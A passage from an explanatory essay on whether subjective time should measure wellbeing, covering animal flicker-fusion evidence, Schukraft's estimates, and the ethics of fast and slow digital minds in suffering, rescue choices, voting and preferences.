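*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, defends subjective time against Mogensen. It rejects the view that wellbeing is simply an amount of value in the universe, with people as its containers. It argues that wellbeing matters because it matters to someone, so we should ask how much is happening to that person. This fits the 60,000 throbs well. But a person is arguably made up of experiences. If so, speeding up the experiences may also speed up the person, making it harder to say that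 more is happening to her. The thesis takes this objection seriously and leaves some of the resulting problems open.

### Flickering lights and animal minds

Some animals may experience time faster than people do, so we can use them to test whether such differences can be measured. Jason Schukraft, a philosopher working for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examined 13 possible measures, including how quickly nerves carry signals, how soon an animal reacts, and how well its senses separate events that happen close together.

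Schukraft estimated a 70 per cent chance that some animals experience time at least twice as fast as others for much of their waking lives. He thought the fastest were no more than a hundred times faster than the slowest, with humans near the middle, so few animals would be more than ten times faster or slower than a person. Songbirds and honeybees seemed likely to be two to ten times faster than humans.

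These estimates are rough because each measure has problems. The smallest land mammals react about 17 times faster than the largest, but many fast reactions are unconscious. A person who touches a hot stove pulls her hand away before she feels any pain. Tomasik found a theoretical model in which a mouse's neurons fire 6.18 times a second on average and a human's 1.68 times. That would make the mouse only 3.7 times faster, and Tomasik wasn't sure firing rates have much to do with experience.

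The best-studied measure is the critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady.

| Animal | Flashes per second | Compared with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Leatherback turtle | about 15 | 0.25 |
| Trout | about 27 | 0.45 |
| Human | about 60 | 1 |
| Salmon | about 72 | 1.2 |
| Dog | about 80 | 1.3 |
| Pied flycatcher | about 146 | 2.4 |

It would be surprising if a salmon's pain felt nearly three times as long as a trout's. In Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*, Schukraft gives several reasons for caution about this measure. People see flicker less well in dim light, but a fly doesn't seem to move faster or buzz at a higher pitch when the lights are dimmed. Sharp timing in an animal's eyes may also serve unconscious reflexes.

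In one experiment, Eagleman and two colleagues dropped 20 people 31 metres at an amusement park. The volunteers thought their own falls lasted 36 per cent longer than other people's, but they were no better at seeing rapid flicker while they fell. This suggests either that flicker doesn't measure felt duration or that the fall only seemed longer in memory. The volunteers also knew they were safe, so the fall may not have changed their experience of time as a real accident might.

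Schukraft put the chance that species differ in their experience of time at 71 per cent. If they do, he saw a 55 per cent chance that flicker roughly tracks the difference under ideal conditions. Multiplying the two gives a 39 per cent chance that both are true.

Clinton Haarlem, who studied flicker for a thesis at Trinity College Dublin, found that healthy people differ substantially in how fast a flicker they can see, though each person's limit stays stable over time. If that limit measured how much someone suffers in a minute, a dentist short of anaesthetic should save it for the patients who can see the fastest flicker. The evidence for such a link is weak, and few dentists would want to rely on it.

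The speed of experience would be much easier to measure in an emulation than in an animal. A uniform speed-up would change reaction times, nerve signals and flicker perception by the same factor, so the measures would agree. The animal evidence can't show whether the extra experience matters morally, though, and the differences it covers are far smaller than a thousandfold speed-up.

### One mind or a thousand people

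Under the subjective rule, a mind at k = 1,000 has as much experience in a day as a thousand people. If she is in pain all day, she suffers for nearly three subjective years. Her total suffering may not be exactly a thousand times that of one person in pain for the same day, because people get used to some pains and find others harder to bear over time. Mogensen notes that Shulman and Bostrom use the speed of digital minds as one reason to think that such minds could eventually have most of the world's wellbeing.

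One reason to accept the subjective rule is that it treats equal amounts of thought and feeling equally. If the computing power a mind needs is proportional to its speed, the same hardware could run one person at k = 1,000 or a thousand people at k = 1. The total subjective time is the same, so under the subjective rule both uses of the hardware produce about the same amount of wellbeing, if everyone is equally happy. If wellbeing is measured by clock time instead, the thousand people have a thousand times as much, and a million people at k = 1/1,000 would be better still, given enough memory to store them.

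At Hanson's middle estimate, his slowest retirees run at a ten-billionth of human speed, so a happy retiree has about three milliseconds of experience in a year. If we measure wellbeing by clock time, those three milliseconds are worth as much as another person's whole happy year. A pinprick that lasts one subjective second at k = 1/1,000,000 takes eleven and a half days, so by the same measure it is as bad as eleven and a half days of ordinary pain, which is hard to believe.

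The subjective rule also has results that many people would find hard to accept. Suppose engineers can save either the woman or 900 people who live at ordinary speed, and everyone they save will live for one more year. The woman would have 1,000 subjective years and the others would have 900 between them. If we add up the experience, the engineers should save the woman.

Her speed may not be the reason. Suppose she lived at k = 1 and had a thousand ordinary years ahead of her. Many people would still rather save the 900, because they don't think one very long life can outweigh so many shorter ones. The subjective rule measures how long each person's experience lasts, but it doesn't settle whether we may add up different people's experiences. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad's survey of expert forecasts, points out that such addition is not obviously legitimate.

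Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, warns that the number of individuals, the amount of cognitive work and the amount of welfare can differ. The woman does as much thinking as a thousand ordinary people, but she is one individual, and for some purposes we should probably count her once. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake an eighth longer each day than someone who sleeps eight, but nobody thinks the shorter sleeper should get an extra eighth of a vote. Even if a fast mind's pain counts for more, it doesn't follow that the woman should have a thousand votes, as she would under Hanson's proposal to weight votes by speed.

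### Letting preferences decide

A commenter on *The Subject in Subjective Time* suggested that subjective and objective time matter only as much as the people affected care about them. The commenter cared about both, because subjective time affects a person's own state and someone who misses a stretch of objective time misses the chance to change the world during it.

The prison example shows why this is attractive. Suppose the woman has young children who live at ordinary speed. The judge could lock her up for four subjective years, which would take 35 ordinary hours, or pause her for four ordinary years. She would experience no time during the pause, but she might much prefer the cell, because the pause would make her miss four years of her children's lives.

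Preferences are less helpful for a dog or a baby, who can be in pain but has no view on which clock should measure it. We also need a way to weigh preferences when they conflict. Bostrom (2006), in *Desire, time and ethical weight*, argues that a desire has more ethical weight the longer a person has had it, measured in subjective time. If so, a wish that the woman has had since yesterday is 2.7 subjective years old and may outweigh one that the man has had for a month. Anyone who rejects subjective time for pain will probably reject it for desires too. If the man and the woman with toothache both want to be treated first, the technician still has to decide whether her wish counts for more because she is faster.
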